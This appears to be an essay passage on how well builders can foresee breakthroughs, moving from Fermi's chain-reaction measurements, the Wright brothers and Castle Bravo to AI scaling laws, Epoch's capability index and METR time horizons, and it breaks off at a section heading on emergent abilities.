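One success cannot show that a 10% forecast was wrong, though Yudkowsky uses this story to show how badly experts judge how far off a technology is. When the forecast was made, nobody knew whether a splitting uranium atom released any neutrons. On 3 March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn showed in an afternoon that it did, using a gram of rented radium. Szilard and Fermi then found that uranium in water emitted more neutrons than it absorbed, and were too optimistic in believing that such a mixture would sustain a chain reaction. A visitor, George Placzek, explained that the water absorbed too many neutrons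 for this to work, and that with less water the uranium would absorb more.

Whether a pile could work depended on *k*, the ratio of the number of neutrons in one generation to the number in the generation before. The team called *k* the reproduction factor and calculated it for an infinitely large pile. Impurities lower *k* by absorbing neutrons. If *k* is below 1, no pile of those materials will run, however big it is. If *k* is above 1, a pile will run once it reaches a critical size, because a bigger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface.

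At first, Fermi's team could not tell whether *k*, the neutron reproduction factor, was above or below 1. They calculated it by multiplying three quantities, each known only to within about 20%, so the result was uncertain by about 35%. Natural uranium and graphite can give a *k* of about 1.1 at best, so the error was several times larger than the amount by which *k* could exceed 1. Fermi later admitted that optimists tended to report high values and pessimists like himself low ones. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), in 1941 nobody knew whether *k* could ever exceed 1.

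They solved the problem by measuring *k* directly on small test piles. They put a source of neutrons at the bottom of a column of graphite and uranium and measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out higher up. The better the material multiplies neutrons, the more slowly they thin out. To a good approximation,

*k* = 1 + *L*² (2π²/*a*² − 1/*b*²)

where *a* is the width of the column, *b* is the height over which the number of neutrons falls to about 37%, and *L* measures how far a neutron travels before something absorbs it. For test pile 18, Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, gives a width of 256.9 cm, a *b* of 62.74 cm and an *L*² of 712 cm², which makes *k* 1.032. The column was far too small to sustain a reaction, but it showed that a large enough pile of the same material would.

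The official history, Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, gives the earlier values in this table, and Fermi's report gives the last three.

| Date | Material tested | *k* |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Commercial uranium oxide, 2 to 5% impurities | about 0.87 |
| May 1942 | Cleaner oxide, under 1% impurities | about 0.98 |
| July 1942 | Purified oxide | 1.007 |
| Later in 1942 | Purified oxide (pile 18) | 1.032 |
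| Later in 1942 | The same oxide in better graphite (pile 27) | 1.039 |
| Later in 1942 | Uranium metal in the best graphite (pile 29) | 1.07 |

The July value was the first above 1, and it came five months before the reaction. Just before that measurement, Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, had predicted that pure materials would bring *k* to 1.04 or 1.05 if the team pumped the air out of the pile. His forecast was good but slightly cautious, since the air turned out not to matter. The army was confident enough to negotiate with DuPont over a $350 million plant based on the pile before the pile had run.

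The second threshold required a different measurement. Every night during construction, the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the stray neutrons had made it. This activity, *A*, grew quickly as the pile grew, but it was hard to extrapolate because it headed toward infinity. The team therefore plotted *R*²/*A*, where *R* is the pile's effective radius. If *k* were exactly 1, *A* would grow in proportion to *R*², so the ratio would stay constant. If *k* is above 1, the ratio falls as the pile grows and reaches zero at the critical size.

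The first three columns below are from Fermi. The last column shows where a straight line through each row and the one above it would reach zero.

| Layers built | Activity *A* (counts per minute) | *R*²/*A* | Predicted critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 47.5 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49.5 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53.0 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54.3 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 55.8 |

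The pile became critical at about layer 56, and the team stopped at 57. Even this crude method, used when the pile was less than half built, would have predicted the critical point only about eight layers too early, which is an error on the safe side. Someone with only the raw counts would have seen them rise faster and faster without knowing at which layer the pile would become critical.

The design calculations were less accurate than the nightly measurements. Smyth reports that the pile reached critical size at three quarters of the height the most cautious estimates required. The test piles had made *k* look slightly too low, by 0.003 or 0.004 according to Fermi. The mistake did no harm because neutron-absorbing cadmium strips were already in place and the team was checking the neutron count every day.

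On the day of the experiment, George Weil pulled out the last control rod in steps, and at each step Fermi predicted where the neutron count would level off. Just after the last step, Fermi told Compton that this time the count would not level off. Outsiders knew nothing of this. Goodyear made a square balloon to enclose the pile in case the team needed to remove the air, but never learned what it was for.

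### The Wright brothers

Wilbur Wright's misjudgement about flight has a similar history. In August 1901 he and his brother Orville came home from Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, where their glider had produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. In 1908 Wilbur told a French audience that he had said to Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers made their first powered flights on 17 December 1903.

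His gloom had a specific cause. Engineers calculated the lift of a wing, in pounds, as

lift = *K* × *S* × *V*² × *C*

where *S* is the area of the wing in square feet, *V* is the speed in miles per hour, and *C* depends on the shape of the wing and its angle to the wind. The usual value for *K*, the pressure coefficient of air, was 0.005 and dated from the eighteenth century. The brothers took their values of *C* from tables by the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal. The glider disagreed with the calculation, so something in the calculation was wrong or they had misapplied it, and they did not know which.

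They found out within months. From their glider measurements they put *K* at about 0.0033, which by itself cuts the calculated lift by a third. That autumn they also built a wind tunnel, a wooden box six feet long with a fan at one end. They tested about 200 small model wings in it and had their own tables by the end of the year. They had discovered that everyone's numbers were unreliable, which had at first looked like a reason to give up, and they were now among the very few people who had better ones.

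The Wright brothers designed their next glider from their new wind tunnel tables and made between 700 and 1,000 glides with it in September and October 1902. It produced the lift they expected, and after they made the rudder movable they could turn it safely. They still needed an engine and propellers, but they could calculate the requirements for these. They needed about 8 horsepower from an engine of no more than 200 pounds, and their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built one that gave about 12. In the autumn of 1903 the engineer Octave Chanute alarmed the brothers, who had allowed only 5% for power lost in the transmission, by saying that designers normally allowed 20%. They hung sandbags from a drive chain to measure the friction and got 5% again.

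The Wright brothers probably first had grounds to expect success in October 1902, fourteen months before the flight, because by then they had shown in the air that they had enough lift and could control the machine. One could argue for the end of 1901, but at that point they had tested the tables only on models. On 14 December 1903, after a first attempt ended in a stall, Wilbur wrote to his family that there was "now no question of final success", and the brothers flew three days later.

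A builder's failure to see how something can work may therefore last only a few months. But a confident builder can also fail. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown an unpiloted steam-powered model more than half a mile in 1896, and the War Department gave him $50,000 to build an aircraft that could carry a man. The aircraft fell into the Potomac River twice, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. Langley had a working model, money and a deadline, but he had not solved control, and he had not learned from flying the model that he needed to.

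### Castle Bravo

The physicists who designed the Castle Bravo bomb had a mature theory, substantial computing power for the time, and an earlier successful hydrogen bomb test. They expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT. When the United States set the bomb off at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, the explosion was equal to 15 million tons.

The bomb's fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus breaks into helium and tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, and the tritium then fuses with the deuterium and releases energy. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers treated as almost inert. But a fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 too, into helium, tritium and another neutron. The tritium provided extra fuel, and the additional neutrons split more of the bomb's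 uranium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

The bomb's builders expected it to work, but it was 2.5 times as powerful as they had predicted because their theory left out one reaction. The following month, the theory overestimated the yield of a different design, which its builders expected to be about a million tons of TNT and which was roughly a tenth of that.

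The Chicago team's theory had also been slightly wrong, but they could add one layer at a time, count the neutrons after each, and stop if necessary. The bomb's designers could not set it off in stages. A laboratory measurement of lithium-7 could have warned them, but only if they had suspected that lithium-7 mattered. Builders of artificial general intelligence could be in the same position if a single training run made a system much more capable. They might correctly predict that the next system would be more capable and still badly underestimate how capable it would be.

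### Early false alarms in AI

Earlier deliberate efforts to advance AI were mostly too optimistic. In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten researchers spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College working on "artificial intelligence", a name the proposal introduced. They thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance that summer on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves.

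The 1956 workshop gave the field its name and brought many of its leaders together, but it produced no joint solution to any of these problems. The most impressive program shown there was the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had largely developed beforehand. The workshop proposal greatly underestimated the size of the problems, but its aims were more modest than building a thinking machine in one summer, which people sometimes say the organisers expected to do. It is therefore a weak example of a false alarm about AGI.

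Herbert Simon is a stronger example. He had helped build the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. In a 1958 paper, he and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, almost forty years later. In a 1965 book on automation, Simon went further and predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which amounts to a forecast of AGI by 1985.

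Simon had some basis for his claim. He had watched a program do something that people had thought required intelligence, and other programs soon did more. But he had no equivalent of *k*. He could count the problems that the programs had solved, but he couldn't tell from that count how many kinds of problem remained or how much harder they were.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 with a ten-year plan and a numerical target. The planners wanted computers with many processors that would carry out between 100 million and a billion steps of logical inference per second. They hoped these machines would understand speech, translate between languages and hold conversations with their users. The ministry spent about 54 billion yen, roughly $400 million, on the project. The goal was less than AGI, but no government had come closer to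 funding AGI.

The project built computers with hundreds of processors, wrote a programming language and an operating system for them, and greatly increased the speed of inference. But the machines did not converse or translate as the planners had hoped, and in 1992 the ministry gave the software away. Language models now do most of what the planners wanted, but their method has little to do with fast logical inference. The project's engineers could have reported excellent progress every year in inference speed, which turned out not to be the important measure.

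These cases affect how much weight to give builders who say they can see the way to AGI. Simon sincerely believed he could see it, and he was wrong by decades. Three projects are too few to calculate a false-alarm rate, and current developers can judge from far more capable systems than Simon had. Still, working inside the leading project and seeing real progress has not been enough to make such forecasts reliable in the past.

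### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to count how often technology advances abruptly, which stories like these cannot show. It wanted to learn whether AI is likely to make a sudden jump as it approaches human-level ability (AI Impacts, 2015).

AI Impacts calls an advance a discontinuity if it takes some measure of progress well above what the earlier trend predicted, and it expresses the size of the jump in years of past progress. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of computer chess, where the best rating jumped in 2007 by slightly more than five years' worth of earlier progress. That jump is too small for AI Impacts' main count, which starts at ten years. The group calls a jump large if it is at least a hundred years, and robust if it clearly departs from the earlier trend.

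The size of a jump depends on how one extends the earlier trend. Suppose a quantity rises from 50 to 100 over ten years and then leaps to 800. If the trend was a doubling every ten years, the leap equals three doublings, or 30 years of progress. If it was a gain of 5 units a year, the leap equals 140 years of progress, which counts as large. The group acknowledges that it chooses the trend by judgement. A commenter on *observed patterns around major technological advancements* complains more generally that people pick the time window and measure that fit their story, in this case to explain away the suddenness of nuclear weapons.

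AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* examined 38 trends from 21 case studies. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more. In all, 63 events produced 88 jumps, and ten of those events caused a jump that was both large and robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) says that each of these ten contributed more than another century of the previous trend would have. AI Impacts prefers to count events rather than jumps because one event can cause jumps in any number of similar trends.

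A technology's importance is a poor guide to whether it caused a sudden jump in progress. According to AI Impacts, the speed of passenger travel across the Atlantic made at least seven jumps that were each worth more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, but penicillin caused no such jump in the trend of American deaths from syphilis.

The count is limited as evidence of what builders know, because it compares each advance with the public trend and does not record whether the people responsible were surprised. The ten events include the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first nuclear weapons and a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987. Isambard Kingdom Brunel knew years in advance that the *Great Eastern* would be several times bigger than any earlier ship, because he designed it that way. The nuclear physicists had months or years of increasingly good evidence. The superconductor's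 discoverers learned that it worked at about 93 degrees above absolute zero only by cooling a sample and measuring it. Many physicists had thought for years that the limit was near 30. A related material had broken that limit the year before, so the discoverers had reason to hope for more, but they had no theory from which to get the figure.

All three were large jumps, and their builders had anywhere from years of warning to almost none. A sudden advance in AI therefore need not surprise its developers. A smooth trend would not guarantee them a warning either, because they would still need to know which point on the trend was AGI.

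### The argument about AGI

AI Impacts argues that a large jump near AGI is unlikely. The group starts from a low probability because large jumps are rare in technology generally, and the arguments that AGI is an exception did not persuade it, although it calls the question open. It wrote this before finishing its count, when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years.

One such argument is that a developer who has trained one AGI can quickly run a huge number of copies. The reply is that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers immediately, but it replaces a slightly worse one that was already there. Copying can amplify a jump that has some other cause, but it is hard to see how it could create one.

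New technologies can also start at a high level on some measure. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and there had been no series of smaller flying machines leading up to that width. AGI may likewise arrive with some valuable ability already at full strength. The group answers that if the ability matters, it will also affect something people were already measuring, such as how well a company turns resources into profit. A large jump there would be an ordinary discontinuity, and those are rare. This is a good reply about effects on the world but a weaker one about what builders see inside a laboratory, because a new ability may exist for weeks before it earns anyone money.

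How rare jumps are also depends on whether one counts them per trend or per advance. About 32% of the trends had a large, robust jump, but many of the trends run for a very long time, and a trend that jumped once in three centuries was predictable in almost every year. The rate per advance is therefore much lower, and it is the relevant rate for judging whether AGI itself will arrive with a jump, unless there is some reason to expect one at that particular point. People disagree about whether there is such a reason.

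### Which cases people remember

The group also looked for trends where it expected to find jumps. People suggested technologies that might have advanced abruptly, and the researchers did a quick check before studying the promising ones. This should make jumps look more common than they are. A separate survey, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8%. The 8% depends on that guess, but the gap between it and 32% gives some idea of how much the choice of cases can matter.

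The famous anecdotes are selected far more heavily. People repeat Wilbur Wright's remark because he flew two years later. They would have had little reason to remember an inventor who said in 1901 that his machine was fifty years off and was right. Fermi's "Nuts!" has survived for the same reason, and *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, now retells it in the debate about AI risk. Finding out how often a pessimistic builder is about to succeed would require a list of all pessimistic builders, including the forgotten ones, and nobody has compiled one. Simon's forecasts have the opposite bias, because people remember them for failing.

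Single cases can still refute a general rule. The layer counts in Chicago show that builders sometimes know how far they have to go, and Castle Bravo shows that a good theory does not always prevent surprises. But these cases cannot show whether AGI will be more like Chicago or Castle Bravo.

The Chicago team's success depended on unusual advantages, and Simon had nothing comparable. Theory had fixed the threshold for *k* at exactly 1 before anyone came near it. The team could measure *k* in a small, harmless column, and they could approach the critical size slowly and go back if necessary. The Wrights had similar advantages. An aircraft can fly level if its lift equals its weight and its thrust equals its drag, and they could measure each of these separately.

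For AI, the closest counterpart is the scaling laws, which also let developers learn about a large system from small ones, but no known value of the loss corresponds to *k* = 1. There may be no such value, since general intelligence could consist of many abilities that arrive separately. Somebody may also find a better quantity to measure. In 1941 Fermi could not determine *k* accurately enough to be useful, and a year later he could predict the layer at which the pile would become critical. But he knew from the start that *k* was the number he needed to measure and that it had to be greater than 1.

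## Predicting a model before it is trained

A scaling law lets developers estimate a large model's training loss before they pay to train it. The usual form is

*L*(*C*) = *L*₀ + *A* · *C*^(−*α*)

where *C* is the amount of computation, *L* is the loss at the end of training, and *L*₀, *A* and *α* are numbers that the developers work out from small models. *L*₀ is the error that would remain however much computation they used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest of the loss shrinks by the same proportion each time the computation grows by the same factor.

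In a hypothetical example, a company trains three small models, each with 100 times as much computation as the one before, and wants to know what another hundredfold increase would achieve.

| Computation | Loss | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | |
| 100 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8 (predicted) | 0.2 (predicted) |

The drop halves from one row to the next, so the next drop should be 0.2. If the drops keep halving, the remaining ones add up to 0.4, which puts the floor *L*₀ at 1.6. The first model was 1.6 above that floor, so *A* is also 1.6. A hundredfold increase halves the distance to the floor, so 100^(−*α*) is one half and *α* is about 0.15.

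Small errors grow when developers extrapolate. If the third model had come out at 2.05 because of a badly chosen setting, the same steps would give a prediction of 1.90 for the large model and a floor of 1.78. Developers therefore train many small models. They also keep the recipe (the network's design, the data and the training settings) as constant as they can, because a curve fitted to one recipe may not hold for another.

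### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code excluded from the training data. It based the forecast on small models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, without using any results from GPT-4's own training. OpenAI called the prediction highly accurate and published a graph, but gave no figure for the error.

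OpenAI also predicted part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It fitted a curve to the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that solve a problem. An improvement from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 therefore counted as much as one from one in ten to ten in ten. OpenAI registered the predictions before training finished.

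This method works only if the small models sometimes succeed, because a model that never solves a problem adds no point to the curve. One success in 1,000 attempts is enough. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems for this reason and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the graph for the third-easiest group and said its predictions for the other five were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

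Performance on other tasks could not be predicted. For example, larger models had done worse than smaller ones on a task called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet without being swayed by its outcome. GPT-4 reversed this trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

Builders can sometimes predict an ability from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. But the abilities they most want to predict are probably like the 15 hardest problems, which OpenAI had no good way to forecast from its small models.

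### From loss to tasks

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed 46 tasks from an earlier study to check whether a falling loss predicts better performance. Only 18 tasks (39%) had scores that rose in a straight line after some simple transformation of the loss, which makes them easy to extrapolate. On the others, scores were too noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction, or improved abruptly.

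Lourie and his colleagues also found that the text used to measure the loss can change which training text looks better. On a question-answering test called CoQA, one collection looked better than another when they measured the loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer choices. All the data came from two earlier projects that may share biases, and the researchers acknowledge that better methods could make such forecasts reliable.

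A team at Apple got much better results five months later by leaving out the loss and predicting accuracy directly from computation. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used the formula

−log *Q* = *A* / *C*^*α*

where *Q* is the share of correct answers, adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. They fitted it to cheaper models and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much computation. Across twelve benchmarks the average error was about 2 percentage points. It was smallest on science questions, at 0.5 points, and largest on school mathematics, at 5.6.

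The two results are compatible because the Apple team varied the computation while keeping the data and the ratio of data to model size the same, whereas Lourie's team compared models from different set-ups. Builders can control their own recipe, so the Apple experiment is closer to their situation. But the Apple team extrapolated by a factor of only 6.7, compared with OpenAI's 1,000, and fitted its curves only to models that scored at least 5 points better than guessing. Like OpenAI, it could predict how an ability would grow only after the ability had begun to show.

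Another way around the problem is to replace the score with a smoother measure. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) tested models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of data. On its benchmarks, results from all the models fell on a single curve when plotted against the loss. On the tests that small models nearly always failed, however, the researchers measured how much probability the models gave to the correct answer. That probability can rise smoothly for a long time before a model starts answering correctly, which is one reason scores can jump while the loss falls steadily.

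The loss is a much poorer guide when people compare models from different developers. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tried to rank 18 models by their ability on difficult reasoning tests. Ranking them by their loss on ordinary web text scored 0.36, on a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. Ranking them by how well they predicted each next word in solutions written by stronger models raised the score to 0.81. A model that cannot solve a problem may still recognise the crucial step in a solution. Similar measures roughly halved the error when the team extrapolated accuracy during training over an 18-fold increase in computation.

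Builders could use this method to get early evidence of abilities that ordinary tests miss, though they would still have to choose the tasks and obtain worked solutions.

Even forecasts of the loss can fail when they extend to models trained with much more computation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula, a common scaling law that treats model size and the amount of data separately, on models with up to 50 times as much computation as the largest ones used to fit it. The formula's predictions got worse as that gap widened. OpenAI's successful forecast across a 10,000-fold gap was a single published case, and the company had designed its training system to be predictable.

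### Reinforcement learning

All these forecasts concern pre-training. Developers now spend a growing share of their computation on reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI increased this computation more than tenfold between its successive reasoning models o1 and o3.

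Khatri's team found that the pass rate, *R*, follows an S-shaped curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

Here *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *M* is the amount of computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* controls how steep the curve is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, *M* is 10,000 chip-hours and *B* is 1. It reaches 40% after 10,000 chip-hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000. Further training with the same recipe could add at most 4 points.

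In their largest test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. That extended the forecast over a factor of two in computing, whereas OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's loss over a factor of 10,000. The curve's ceiling also depended on technical details. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison, and some methods that looked better in short runs fell behind in long ones. A builder who can forecast the results of one training recipe may therefore still be surprised by the results of an improved one.

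These forecasts were for new problems from the same collection as the training problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested how well such forecasts carry over to other subjects, again over roughly a doubling of computation. Predictions for mathematics, which the models had practised, held up well, but those for coding and planning were less reliable. The experiment also showed that it can be hard to foresee a ceiling. A curve that levels off and one that rises forever fitted the early results almost equally well, but the one that rises forever then predicted too much progress.

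*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no scaling law holds for arbitrary reinforcement learning tasks. One difficulty is that the model learns from its own attempts, so its training data changes as it improves, whereas the text used in pre-training stays the same whatever the model does.

Developers can often forecast a model's loss after pre-training, but they know much less about how reinforcement learning will then change it. If the decisive ability depends on that second stage, a good forecast of the loss will give them little warning.

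### Smooth averages and sudden jumps

Builders can also look beyond individual training runs to how the best models improve over time. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

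By Epoch's figures, the highest score was about 142 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. It rose about 14 points a year over the whole period and 16 a year over the last thirteen months. The trend has changed before, though. Epoch found that the highest score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

Scores on individual tests have been far less regular. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10% of test takers and GPT-4 in the top 10%, though the jump is smaller in exam points, from 213 to 298 out of 400. Both models got 2 out of 5 on an English literature exam and were in the bottom 5% at competitive programming. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, rose from under 1% to 62.7% between March and September 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation.

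An average can rise smoothly even if everything in it jumps. If an index averages 20 tests, and the score on each test jumps from 10% to 90% with a single release, each jump raises the average by 4 points. If five tests jump each year, at different times, the average rises steadily by 20 points a year. Someone who follows the average can predict it well without knowing which five tests will jump next. Epoch's index is more sophisticated than an average, but it has the same limitation.

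This matters because how dangerous or useful a system is may depend on one particular ability. Builders who know that the index will rise by 15 points next year still do not know whether the new model will be able to run a research project.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to interpret. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. The tasks mostly involve software.

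Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how METR calculates a model's time horizon. People with the right skills do the tasks while METR times them, and each model attempts every task about eight times. METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of four hours might succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Real curves can be flatter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

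*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later revised its set of tasks, and the forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* put the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months. At the first rate, the horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year; at the second, it grows more than tenfold.

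To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and by 2026 it had few left for the most capable models. Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether progress had really sped up or only appeared to by chance. In May 2026, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least that long.

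The same model shows how much a conclusion can depend on the measure. Its result on METR's chart caused alarm online, but Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, pointed out that it was close to the trend on Epoch's broader index. He also objected that a 50% success rate is a low standard and that software is only one kind of work.

METR published results from an enlarged set of tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities in the rest of its title as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on a report by The Information, states that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The longer tasks have therefore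 raised the limit on what can be measured, and the exponential trend seems to have continued.

The new tests also included work that requires judgement, on which the models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and that its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily use reinforcement learning to improve a model's programming because a computer can check whether a program works, but they have no comparable way to check whether a research idea is good.

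Critics doubt that the trend means much even for software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* suggests that the method helps produce a straight line, because METR assumes the shape of the curve and mostly adds models it expects to set a record. These objections weaken any exact estimate of how long a task a model can do. They do less to weaken the claim that models have improved enormously, since earlier models managed tasks that take people a few minutes and current ones complete some that take days.

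### Which value is AGI?

If Epoch's index keeps rising by 15 points a year from 167, it will reach 180 in about ten months and 250 in five and a half years. AGI could correspond to either score. The index gives no reason to prefer one, because its scale comes from comparing models and tests with one another, and no point on it marks the full range of human intellectual work.

Time horizons have a more natural unit but the same problem. People do jobs that last for years, so one could say AGI needs a horizon of a year or a whole career. One would also have to choose a success rate, since succeeding half the time is not enough for a surgeon or an accountant. Even a machine that could complete year-long software projects might be unable to tell a good research idea from a bad one.

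The slope can also change, and builders may see this before anyone else. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single step at Claude Mythos Preview. METR cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report. If the estimate is right, the builders knew that the line had become steeper while outsiders could reasonably doubt it, though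 even the builders did not know where on the line AGI was.

Developers can interpret the numbers better by comparing them with real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the 80% time horizons expected from the capability index with records of tasks inside two AI companies. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and about nine minutes at Google. The expected horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap may be because METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times faster.

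The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI can learn from records like these what a score of 167 means for its own research, but it can't learn what a score of 180 means until it builds a model that scores 180.

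## Experiments on abilities that appear abruptly

The worry that larger models will surprise their builders owes a lot to the graphs in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The graphs plot language models' test scores against the computation used to train them. The scores stay near the level of guessing as the models grow, sometimes over several tenfold increases in computation, and then climb steeply. Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it.

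Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model must solve a new problem without further training. The table gives the size at which some abilities first appeared.

| Task | Model family | Size, in billions of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 |
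| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | GPT-3 | 175 |
| Answering truthfully where people often repeat falsehoods | Gopher | 280 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 |

These sizes are less definite than they look. Krakauer and colleagues give the scores on three-digit addition as 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. The largest rise is between two models that differ thirteenfold in size, and testing models of intermediate size might have shown a more gradual increase. The size at which an ability appears also depends on how the model was trained. Wei's team counted 14 tasks on which GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, and another model, with 137 billion, did no better than guessing, while a version of PaLM with only 62 billion did better than guessing.

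On the last task in the table, GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given a single example, even at its largest size. Its developers at OpenAI suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later did better than guessing with PaLM, a larger model with the same general design as GPT-3. OpenAI's explanation was reasonable, but its developers did not foresee that a larger model of the same kind would be enough.

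### Jumps that come from the scoring

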